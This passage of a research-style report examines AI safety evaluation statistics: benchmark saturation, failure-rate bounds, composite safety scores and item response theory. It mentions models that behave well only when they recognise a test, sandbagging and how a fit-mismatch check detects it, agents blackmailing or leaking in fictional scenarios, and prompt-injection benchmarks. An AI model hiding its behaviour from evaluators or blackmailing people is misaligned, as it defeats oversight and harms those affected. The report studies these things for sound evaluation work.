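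Large errors also appeared among loans made after 2008, when the private securitization that Rajan and colleagues studied had almost disappeared. The effect of a borrower's circumstances on default had changed too. In 2007, a borrower who made no down payment was about 18 percentage points more likely to default than one who borrowed less than 60% of the house's value. For purchase loans in 2016, the difference was 0.9 points. Kiefer and Mayock attribute such changes to shifts in how facts known when a loan is made relate to later events in borrowers' lives, such as job loss.

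Giving the models the actual later values of house prices, unemployment and mortgage rates reduced many of the errors. The 2006 model's underprediction for 2007 loans fell from 37% to 12% for purchase loans, but only from 52% to 32% for refinancing loans. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and can fit more complicated patterns, usually did worse than the standard model. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Kiefer and Mayock turned the random forests' output into yes-or-no predictions before counting defaults.

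These results show that default models can fail badly without a boom in private securitization. They don't show that securitization was harmless before 2007 or explain why the earlier errors became so much larger for poorly documented loans. Kiefer and Mayock also measured only whether the models predicted the right number of defaults, not whether they ranked borrowers correctly.

The two papers also disagree about the remedy. Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history can make predictions worse by mixing periods in which lenders behaved differently. Kiefer and Mayock found that training on a mix of good and bad economic conditions generally made the standard model more stable. Both could be right, because a longer history can improve or worsen predictions depending on whether old conditions return.

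### The Lucas critique

Rajan and colleagues present their result as an example of the Lucas critique, economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument against the forecasting models governments used to choose policies. A fitted model summarises how people behaved under past policies, so its weights no longer apply if a new policy gives people reason to behave differently. Past data might show, for instance, that unemployment falls when inflation rises. But if a government deliberately raises inflation, workers and firms come to expect it and set wages accordingly, and unemployment may not fall.

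Lucas's critique suggests modelling the decisions themselves, using quantities that the policy doesn't change. A simplified version of Rajan and colleagues' theory shows how this works for lenders. Suppose investigating a borrower costs $200 and prevents an average loss of $500, but the lender benefits only if it keeps the loan. If it sells 35% of its loans, the expected benefit is $325, so investigating is worthwhile. The benefit falls to $150 if it sells 70%, and the lender stops investigating. These shares are roughly the averages for 1997–2000 and for the years after. The model predicts the change without any data on defaults from the new period. It also implies that a rising share of loans sold is a warning sign, and that share was rising for years before the worst defaults.

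However, Rajan and colleagues wrote their model after the crisis had begun, when they already knew which behaviour mattered. A structural model also fails if people stop behaving as it assumes. Theirs assumes that investors realise lenders have stopped investigating borrowers and pay less for the loans. They tested this indirectly using the safest, AAA-rated investments built from these mortgages. These investments have a cushion that absorbs the first losses. If the rating agencies had understood the risk, the cushions should have been thicker where the default model's errors were larger. In loans from 2005 and 2006 there was almost no such relation. The theory may therefore be right about lenders but wrong about investors, and anyone who used it to predict the prices of these investments could have been badly wrong.

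Merton's model has a similar weakness, because it assumes constant volatility, which users usually estimate from the past year's share prices. If a calm year gives an estimate of 20% for the example company's assets but the next year's volatility is 40%, the model gives a default probability of 3.3% when the true probability is 22%.

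## Benchmark saturation: when models score too close together to compare

As AI models improve, the best ones can score so close together on a benchmark that the gaps are no larger than chance would produce. Researchers call this saturation. The mortgage models of 2006 predicted far too few defaults but still gave different borrowers different scores, whereas the scores on a saturated benchmark no longer reliably distinguish the best models. Saturation affects both fitted and mechanistic metrics, because both often use benchmark scores as inputs.

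### Measuring saturation

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks for language models, most of them tests of knowledge or skill rather than safety. For each benchmark they took the five best scores from a public leaderboard and calculated

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ is the best score, s₅ is the fifth best, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them:

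SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m]

The effective number of test items is m. The index is 1 if the first- and fifth-ranked models tie, and it approaches 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high from 0.7 and very high from 0.9. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, 14 of them very high.

Akhtar and colleagues set m to √n, where n is the number of items, rather than to n itself, because benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand and the largest would otherwise hardly ever count as saturated. Suppose the best model scores 96% on 1,000 items and the fifth scores 94%. With m = √1,000, or about 32, the standard error is 5.5 percentage points and the index is 0.88, which is high saturation. With m = 1,000, the standard error is 1.0 point and the index is about 0.01.

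The same thing happens with real benchmarks. The table below shows five cases from Akhtar and colleagues. The last column gives the result of their formula using the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index with √n | Index with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (regularly updated mix of tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Math-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
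| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

Akhtar and colleagues report that when the full n is used, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stay in the same saturation band, out of five. The order of the benchmarks hardly changes, with a rank correlation of 0.92. So the index is a reasonable guide to which benchmarks are more saturated, but the figure of 29 out of 60 depends heavily on a convention.

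Questions written from the same template overlap, so 1,000 of them carry less information than 1,000 independent questions, but replacing n with √n in the formula seems much too severe. Kaur (2026) describes the standard correction in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. If each template produces 25 questions and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 questions are worth about 290 independent ones, whereas √n would give 32.

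Using the full n has a different problem. The formula compares the best and fifth models, which are identified from the scores themselves. If five models are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest score will still be about 1.6 standard errors above the lowest on average. That gives an index of about 0.07, so a benchmark would usually look unsaturated even if its top five models were equally good. The two-point gap in the example is 2.05 standard errors, and five equally good models would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. A buyer should want more evidence before paying extra for the top-scoring model.

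### What goes with saturation

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend alone was not statistically significant. In a regression that included many properties, age and test size had the most consistent effects. Akhtar and colleagues suspect that developers gradually optimise their models for familiar tests. The data also fit the simpler explanation that people designed the older tests for weaker models.

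Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index itself depends on test size. If the test in the example had 16,000 items and the scores stayed at 96% and 94%, the index would fall from 0.88 to 0.59 without any change in the models. Using larger tests is still good advice because they measure small gaps more precisely.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Crowdsourced benchmarks were more saturated, but they were also older, and it's hard to separate the two effects with only 60 benchmarks. Age also seems to explain why multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, since the multilingual ones were on average 16 months younger. Saturation did not differ meaningfully between multiple-choice benchmarks and those where models wrote their own answers.

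Surprisingly, keeping test questions private did not seem to prevent saturation. However, only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a benefit. Private questions also protect only against memorised answers, so scores on a private test will still converge if models get better at the task itself.

### How fast a benchmark can fill up

Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example of an expert-written benchmark that stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. Its first two versions consist of visual puzzles that most people can solve. But Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score on the second version rose from 24.03% in the 2025 competition to 91.25% in 2026, when four teams passed 85%.

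The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026. It puts a model into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal, and compares the number of actions it takes with a human baseline. At launch the best model scored 0.50% (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). By July the best verified score was 7.78%, and in September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% in November, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% the same month.

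These are scores on the standard setup, in which a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives results for a setup that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on that setup, and GPT-6.2 Astra later scored 100%. The benchmark therefore still separates the leading models on the standard setup, but it can't measure further improvement on the other.

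The setup can also keep scores artificially low. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times as high when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model write each game's rules as a program and check them against what happened. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13% to 95%.

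Akhtar and colleagues call a plateau that is not near the benchmark's ceiling "stagnation". Their index can't distinguish this from a plateau near the ceiling, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. On a 100-item test where the best model solves one item and the fifth solves none, the index is 0.90. LiveBench, where the top models cluster around 79%, has probably stagnated. The distinction matters most for tests of dangerous capabilities. A developer who saw every model stuck below 1% in March might have concluded that the skill was years away, and would have been proved wrong within six months.

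### What a perfect score says about rare failures

On many safety tests the ceiling is a result with no failures at all. If a model fails on a share p of requests and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A model that fails on 1% of prompts has a 4.9% chance of passing all 300. A perfect result on 300 prompts is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, but not that it is much lower. In general, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean result on n prompts at 95% confidence is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. Kaur calculates that ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes 2,995 clean trials, and 0.001% takes almost 300,000.

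Many of the failures discussed so far happen much less than 1% of the time. To show that a new model helps with non-violent wrongdoing less often than GPT-5.4 did (11.4 times per 100,000 replies), a developer would need to sample about 26,000 replies from ordinary use and find no failures.

Saturation also hides differences between models. Suppose one model fails on 0.1% of a test's prompts and another on 0.01%. The second fails a tenth as often, but on a test with 300 prompts, both will get perfect scores about 72% of the time. Comparing models takes many prompts even when failures are more common. Kaur estimates that a tester needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 0.5% and 1%. With HarmBench's 400 prompts, the tester would detect it about 19% of the time.

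A perfect score can still be informative when failures should be common. AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that fails on 0.5% of such prompts is about 14 times as likely to get a perfect score as one that fails on 1%. When the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the model with the lower rate is only 1.3 times as likely to get one.

These calculations assume that trials are independent, which is often too optimistic. In one of Kaur's examples, Anthropic reported that its model Claude 2 gave a response judged worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 test prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and one of the four prompts produced such responses about half the time. Failures were therefore clustered by prompt, and the count of failing prompts doesn't give the failure rate per response, which is what users would experience.

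The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled 9,089 real user queries. The benchmarks imitate attackers rather than ordinary users, so this difference is not necessarily a flaw. But if the test leaves out a type of attack, no number of clean trials can bound that attack's success rate.

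A better test can sometimes replace a much longer one. Kaur imagines an expert who attacks a model in one long campaign and succeeds against 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model fails on 0.1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.05%, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence. If the expert succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, a failed campaign would provide no evidence, however high the success rate. Testers can estimate the expert's success rate against unsafe models by attacking a model they already know to be unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never publish the result.

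### Ceilings in alignment tests

In recent alignment tests, models score near the maximum in some areas and well below it in others. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) tested 24 models on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours. In many scenarios, a simulated user increased the pressure over several turns. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the responses from 1 (failure) to 5 (exemplary). Its scores correlated at 0.84 with those of human raters on 50 scenarios.

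The average score across the 24 models was 4.65 for refusing to produce harmful content and 4.60 for accepting correction. In 27 scenarios, every model got the same score. Petrova and Burden had to leave these out when they analysed how the behaviours were related, because scores that don't vary can't be correlated with anything. Anyone fitting a safety score would have the same problem, since past data can't determine a weight for a test that all past models passed.

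Protecting privacy was much harder, with an average of 2.56 and a range from 1.22 to 5.00. Models also differed widely on strategic deception and long-term sabotage. Across the whole test, the best model handled 90.0% of scenarios well and the fifth best 79.2%. Akhtar and colleagues' formula with √n gives an index of 0.25 for these pass rates, so the test as a whole is not very saturated. However, the top two models, both from Anthropic, were only 0.1 points apart.

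Evaluation awareness had the highest average, 4.83. Petrova and Burden use it to test whether a model's good behaviour is genuine when someone is evaluating it. This may be the least reassuring ceiling score in the study, because a model that recognises the scenario as a test, as GPT-5.2 usually could with conventional tests, has good reason to behave well in it. We can't infer from the score alone whether such a model would also behave well elsewhere.

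### Solved tasks and lost resolution

Saturation can mean that developers have solved a task. If a test covers the task well and every leading model does it nearly perfectly, developers can stop measuring it so closely. But scores can also saturate because a test is too small or too easy to detect differences that still matter. Petrova and Burden say they can't tell which explanation applies to the ceiling scores they report.

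One way to find out is to give the test to a model deliberately trained to misbehave. If that model also gets top marks, the test is too easy. Another is to look at the hardest items separately. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI evaluation, argues that once models solve the easy majority of items, only the hardest ones distinguish between them. In the example with scores of 96% and 94%, suppose both models always solve the same 930 items. Of the remaining 70, one model solves 30 (43%) and the other solves 10 (14%). These scores are almost four standard errors apart, compared with about two for the whole test. The comparison is fair only if the testers chose the 70 items beforehand, for instance because earlier models failed on them.

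Breaking scores down by subject can help in the same way. *The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) examined 19 multiple-choice benchmarks with 36 models and found that some averages mostly reflected one part of the test. Removing very similar questions considerably changed scores on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, while scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, stayed fairly stable.

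Errors in a benchmark can also make scores level off while models are still improving. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that many tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, rejected correct solutions.

### Can a mechanistic metric saturate?

A risk model that multiplies the probabilities of successive steps can saturate one step at a time. Suppose a cyberattacker must find a flaw (probability 0.5), write a program that exploits it (0.4) and remove data without being noticed (0.1), so the attack succeeds 2% of the time. If AI makes the second step certain for everyone, the figure rises to 5%, and further progress at writing exploits can't raise it. Only the other two steps then distinguish one AI model from another.

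If the second step is certain, this is correct, and the chain shows developers where to look next. But the step's probability may come from a benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, so a later model can't score higher even if it can break into much better-defended systems. The risk models of Murray and colleagues have a similar limit, because they depend on the difficulty of the benchmark tasks a model can solve. Once a model solves the hardest task, its successors get the same estimate however much better they are.

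Saturation affects fitted scores too. A test that every new model passes adds the same amount to each model's total, so the ranking depends only on the remaining tests. The weights on those tests were fitted when the saturated test still helped distinguish between models, and may no longer be suitable. Many safety tests may saturate at about the same time, because scores on them tend to rise with general capability.

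A step that falls to zero is more dangerous because it makes the whole product zero. If the next model in the copyright example failed on none of 500 requests, the chain would predict a bill of $0. But by the rule of three, 500 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as the original 0.6%, so the provider could still owe the full $13,600 a year. A cautious provider would use 0.6% in the chain instead of zero.

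## Composite safety scores compared across language models

A composite safety score combines the results of several tests into one number, making models easy to rank. For example, HELM Safety, a public leaderboard from Stanford University, reports the average of five benchmarks. Some composites weight every test equally, while others base their weights on correlations between test results across past models. Neither kind uses data on real harm, so researchers have had to work out afterwards what the totals measure.

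### Safety benchmarks that track general ability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether safety benchmarks measured anything other than how capable a model was. They started with 26 chat models' scores on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put the tests on a common scale with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Then they gave each model a capability score:

C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

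Each z is the model's standardised result on one test. The weights maximise the variance of C across models, given that their squares add up to 1, which makes this weighted sum the first principal component. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the 12 tests, so one number describes these models' abilities fairly well.

Finally, they used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' ranking on C with their ranking on each safety benchmark. The correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the examples below, a higher benchmark score means a safer model.

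| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral situations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get round refusals | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |
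| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another, so the first three benchmarks in the table look much like further capability tests. Ren and colleagues found that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. They call it "safetywashing" to present an ordinary capability gain as progress on safety.

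The Brier score is often used to measure how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Suppose one model is always 90% confident and is right 90% of the time, while another is always 60% confident and is right 60% of the time. Each model's confidence matches its accuracy perfectly, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24, where lower is better. The scores differ because the Brier score also includes a term that shrinks as a model gets more answers right. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure that leaves this term out.

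A benchmark that correlates highly with capability may still measure safety, because more capable models may really be safer in some respects. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that safety researchers should then work on problems that won't disappear as models improve. A fitted safety score could also keep rising for later models even if their capability made them more dangerous. This would happen if the more capable past models did less harm, because the fit would then give large weights to tests of moral knowledge. The WMDP results suggest that this is possible, since the hazardous knowledge that benchmark tests for grew with general ability.

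The individual correlations are imprecise. Ren and colleagues call correlations below 0.40 low, but with 26 models, an observed correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value from about 0 to 0.7.

### Agent benchmarks that rank the same models differently

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested whether four safety benchmarks for agents, models that act through tools such as e-mail or a browser, could stand in for one another. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and identifies the unsafe ones. InjecAgent and AgentDojo hide malicious instructions in the material an agent reads, and AgentHarm gives the agent harmful tasks to carry out. The researchers ran these benchmarks on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They could compare 18 models on the other three benchmarks, but only five had results on AgentDojo.

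R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 52.7%, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 0.690, higher than that of five of the 21 models with usable results. Those five scored between 0.30 and 0.57, although all of them could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly labeled 97% of the safe records but had an F1 of only 0.702 because it missed many unsafe ones.

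F1 also depends on the share of records that are unsafe. If only 10% were unsafe, a model that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.18, so a change in the inputs can change the score even when the model stays the same. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records, so always answering "unsafe" scores 0.5 regardless of the share.

The three benchmarks ranked the 18 models very differently. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score but judged only 4% of R-Judge's harmless records to be safe. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a small model may score well because it lacks the skill to complete the task. That kind of safety would disappear as models became more skilled.

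Across 18 models, the correlation between clearing harmless records on R-Judge and doing well on AgentHarm was +0.02. Among the first seven models it was −0.64, which seemed to explain the disagreement. But a quarter of random groups of seven from the 18 had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, which is about what two unrelated rankings would produce. The 18-model result is also uncertain, because leaving out one developer's models changed the correlation to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer.

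Another early pattern also weakened as more models were added. The correlation between correctly judging harmless R-Judge records to be safe and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 0.85 across the first nine models to 0.16 across 20. Fitting a composite's weights to the first few models would have built both chance patterns into the composite.

### What the agent benchmarks predict

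Wang and colleagues also compared the benchmarks with three outside tests: completing customer-service tasks, avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and resisting jailbreaks. They measured capability with MMLU and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They converted all scores to ranks, removed the part of each ranking that capability predicted, and correlated what was left.

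| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, unadjusted | +0.60 | −0.44 | +0.08 |
| R-Judge, harmless records cleared | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Of the nine adjusted correlations, only AgentHarm's +0.72 with jailbreak resistance is clearly distinguishable from chance. Its 95% interval is wide, from +0.17 to +0.97, after allowing for similarity between models from the same developer. Two models had no usable AgentHarm result. If both had scored 0.90, the interval would be −0.22 to +0.90. The two tests measure much the same thing, compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is convergent evidence that AgentHarm measures such compliance, not evidence about safety in general. AgentHarm's adjusted correlation with avoiding blackmail and leaks could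 be anywhere from −0.39 to +0.59.

These results all come from 2024–25 models. Wang and colleagues later added newer models, for a total of about 40, but did not run InjecAgent, AgentHarm or AgentDojo on them. They tried R-Judge on eight of the new models, and five qualified for the comparison. With these included, the adjusted correlation between clearing harmless records and avoiding blackmail and leaks fell from +0.41, across the 18 models that had completed all three benchmarks, to +0.23 across 25 models. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks weakened from −0.44 to −0.16, and was +0.07 among the new models alone. Capability's correlation with jailbreak resistance rose from +0.08 to +0.34. Neither change in capability's correlations is statistically clear, and the interval for the first change runs from −0.25 to +0.78.

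The jailbreak figures differ from those of 2024, when Ren and colleagues found correlations of −0.43 to −0.28 between capability and resistance to three kinds of jailbreak. More capable models seem to have gone from slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks to slightly better. The two papers used different attacks and different graders, so this is weak evidence of a real reversal. But it would be unwise to set a composite's weights by assuming that the old correlation still holds.

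A model's safety may depend more on who developed it than on how capable it is. Among three models with similar capability scores, OpenAI's o3-mini avoided blackmail and leaks in 99% of decisions, xAI's Grok-4.3 in 70% and DeepSeek-V3 in 19%.

### Item response theory

A plain average counts every question equally, even one that all models pass. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, estimates how much each question reveals. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a model passes a question is

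P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, which on a safety test might be its tendency to refuse harmful requests. The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model passes half the time. Its discrimination, a, measures how sharply the chance of passing rises around that point.

If a question has a = 2 and b = 0.5, a model with an ability of 0 passes it 27% of the time, and a model with an ability of 1 passes it 73% of the time. With a = 0.5, the figures would be 44% and 56%, so the result would be much weaker evidence of which model was better.

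A program estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty and discrimination together, from a table of which models passed which questions. The resulting metric is fitted, but to other test results rather than to harm.

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied the method to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions. They estimated each model's ability on each benchmark separately. For the 134 models with complete results, they then used factor analysis to see how few hidden dimensions could explain the correlations between the eight abilities. One dimension explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They prefer three, but the statistical criteria disagree, and the only secure conclusion is that there are at least two.

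The first dimension is called refusal strictness. Models at one end do well on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, three collections of harmful requests, while models at the other end do well on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look alarming. The second dimension, truthfulness, combines TruthfulQA with Do-Not-Answer, and the third, contextual harm, combines AdvBench with a benchmark of health questions.

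These names are loose, since Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench are both collections of harmful requests, yet neither belongs to the refusal dimension. The dimensions also match the kind of grader each benchmark uses. Language models grade all four benchmarks in the first dimension, smaller trained scorers grade the two in the second, and a text-matching program grades both in the third. The shared methods that Campbell and Fiske warned about could therefore explain part of this pattern. Grading all eight benchmarks with the same language model would be a good way to test this.

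### Averages that cancel out

The first dimension causes trouble for composites. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench abilities had a correlation of 0.89 with each other, but of between −0.77 and −0.67 with OR-Bench-Hard. If a leaderboard averages the three, very different models can get the same total, as in this hypothetical example:

| Model | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | OR-Bench-Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
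| Strict | 95% | 95% | 30% | 73% |
| Permissive | 65% | 65% | 90% | 73% |

The strict model refuses most harmful and most harmless requests, while the permissive model answers most harmless requests and about a third of the harmful ones. The average also counts nearly the same behaviour twice, because HarmBench and SORRY-Bench rank models very similarly.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging, which raised the mean correlation between the three benchmarks from −0.18 to +0.78. Twenty-five well-chosen questions could then reproduce the models' ranking by average score with a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.79 before. But the reversed composite rises when a model refuses more harmless requests, so it consistently measures strictness and isn't a better safety score. A buyer who wants few harmful replies and few needless refusals has to look at both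 rates or decide how to weigh one against the other.

The problem goes beyond refusals. Across all eight benchmarks, the average correlation between pairs of abilities was 0.10, and the correlation between AHB and TruthfulQA was −0.56. A composite of all eight therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks its makers included.

### New models need new parameters

A question's difficulty and discrimination describe how it worked for the models in the sample and may be wrong even for similar models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two random halves and picked the 25 AdvBench questions that discriminated best in the first half. In the second half, the questions' discrimination was only 28% of the original estimate. Psychologists find the same shrinkage in hiring tests. A statistical adjustment that pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values raised the figure to 68%.

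With the adjustment, they could estimate full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard from about ten questions each, which reduces the testing needed by 97–99%. Choosing each question in light of the model's earlier answers gave 18–34% less error than choosing ten at random. However, they checked this on a randomly held-out quarter of the models, which came from the same generations as the rest. A stricter test would set the parameters using models released before a certain date, then check them on later models.

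The theory itself shows how a short test can become useless. The information a question provides about a model's ability is

I = a²P(1 − P)

For the question with a = 2 and b = 0.5, this is 1.0 for a model whose ability is 0.5, but about 0.004 for a model whose ability is 4. A tester would need about 275 such questions to learn as much about the stronger model as they would learn about the weaker one from a single question. Short tests are especially prone to this problem because their makers pick questions that suit current models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore say, in a shorter post with the same title, that future models will need their own calibration.

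Parameters can also differ between developers. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 81 models' results on HarmBench. On 13 of 398 questions, OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall ability had clearly different pass rates. Scoring different types of request separately reduced the 13 questions to one. The test included only 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models, so it could easily have missed smaller differences.

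Recalibration requires results from several new models. If a single new model passes more questions than its predecessors, the tester can't tell from the total whether the model refuses harmful requests more reliably or its developer trained it on the questions.

A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones doesn't fit the formula, even if its total score looks normal. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used this mismatch to look for sandbagging, which here means behaving differently because of the test. They told models they were being evaluated and asked them to be as cautious as possible, either on every question or only on some. At a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models, the check caught 90% of the cases where caution applied only to the model's weakest category and 97% where it applied only after a trigger phrase, but only 35% where the model was cautious throughout.

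Comparing the model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of those consistently cautious cases. A newly released model has no earlier estimate, so its evaluators would probably not notice if it behaved better on all test questions than in real use. The models in these cases were also following an instruction, and models trained to evade the check may be harder to catch.

Earlier answers are more useful for models already in use. When the researchers retested one model two months later through the same online service, a third of its TruthfulQA results had changed, whereas ordinary variation changes about 2%. A company relying on the old safety score would have had good reason to test again.

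### Building structure into a fitted score

A composite's makers can decide in advance which questions belong together, or include a known cause of the scores, and fit only the rest to the data.

Stewart and colleagues tried grouping the questions. They wanted to study four collections of harmful requests in HELM Safety, but models passed 92–94% of the questions in three of them, so only HarmBench had enough variation. Its questions come in three types: direct requests, requests with a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The researchers withheld a fifth of the responses and predicted them with several versions of item response theory. The log-loss below measures prediction error, and the last column converts it into the typical probability that each version assigned to the actual response.

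| Version | Log-loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension, best version | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten dimensions, found by fitting | 0.282–0.287 | 75% |
| Three dimensions, set by type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven dimensions, set by topic | 0.255 | 77% |

Several dimensions predicted better than one, and dimensions the researchers specified predicted better than those a program found. A likely reason is that the specified version has fewer quantities to fit, which matters with only 81 models. With three dimensions set by type, there are 1,039 quantities, compared with 2,631 when every question can depend on all three.

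The copyright questions differed most from the others, which makes sense because whether a model reproduces a protected text depends largely on whether it memorised that text in training. This difference supports using HarmBench's copyright requests on their own, as in the copyright liability example, instead of its overall score. Even without the copyright questions, separating direct from contextual requests improved predictions, though only from 0.293 to 0.278. The withheld responses came from models whose other answers were in the data, so the study doesn't show that the structure helps with new models.

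Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, added a known cause, the number of parameters in a model. Larger language models usually do better on benchmarks, and researchers call the formulas that describe such improvements scaling laws. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues proposed a version called observational scaling laws. It first summarises a model's scores on familiar benchmarks as a few principal components, s₁ to s_k, and then uses them to predict its score on another benchmark:

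score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁s₁ + … + β_k·s_k + α)))

Within a model family, each component rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so researchers can use small models to forecast how larger ones will do.

Kearns objects that principal components treat all variation in the scores as capability, including the quirks of a single benchmark, such as an odd answer format. Factor analysis allows for such quirks by giving each benchmark its own error, but normally ignores model size. The "structured capabilities model" combines the two ideas:

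capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

benchmark score = weighted sum of capabilities + error

The benchmark scores are on a log-odds scale, with a correction for guessing. The weights w and those in the second line are still fitted.

The data covered 4,395 openly available models and 19 kinds of reasoning problem from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. Kearns left out one kind of problem at a time and estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then fitted the link between those capabilities and scores on the omitted kind, using the lowest 80% of the scores, and tested how well it predicted the top 20%. This is closer to judging a new, stronger model than a random split would be, although the strongest models' other scores were already in the data.

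| Method | Average squared error on the top 20% |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Number of parameters alone | 3.561 |

The structured model's average error was about a fifth lower than that of observational scaling laws, but this is weak evidence that it's better. It had the lower error on 12 of the 19 kinds of problem, and a result at least that good would occur 18% of the time if each model were equally likely to have the lower error on each kind. About 70% of the total difference came from one kind of problem, which involves working out when someone could have done something. Without it, the average errors are 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for the scaling laws. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637 from a test that treats the two sets of errors as unrelated. Comparing the errors problem by problem, which is fairer, gives a p-value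 of about 0.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

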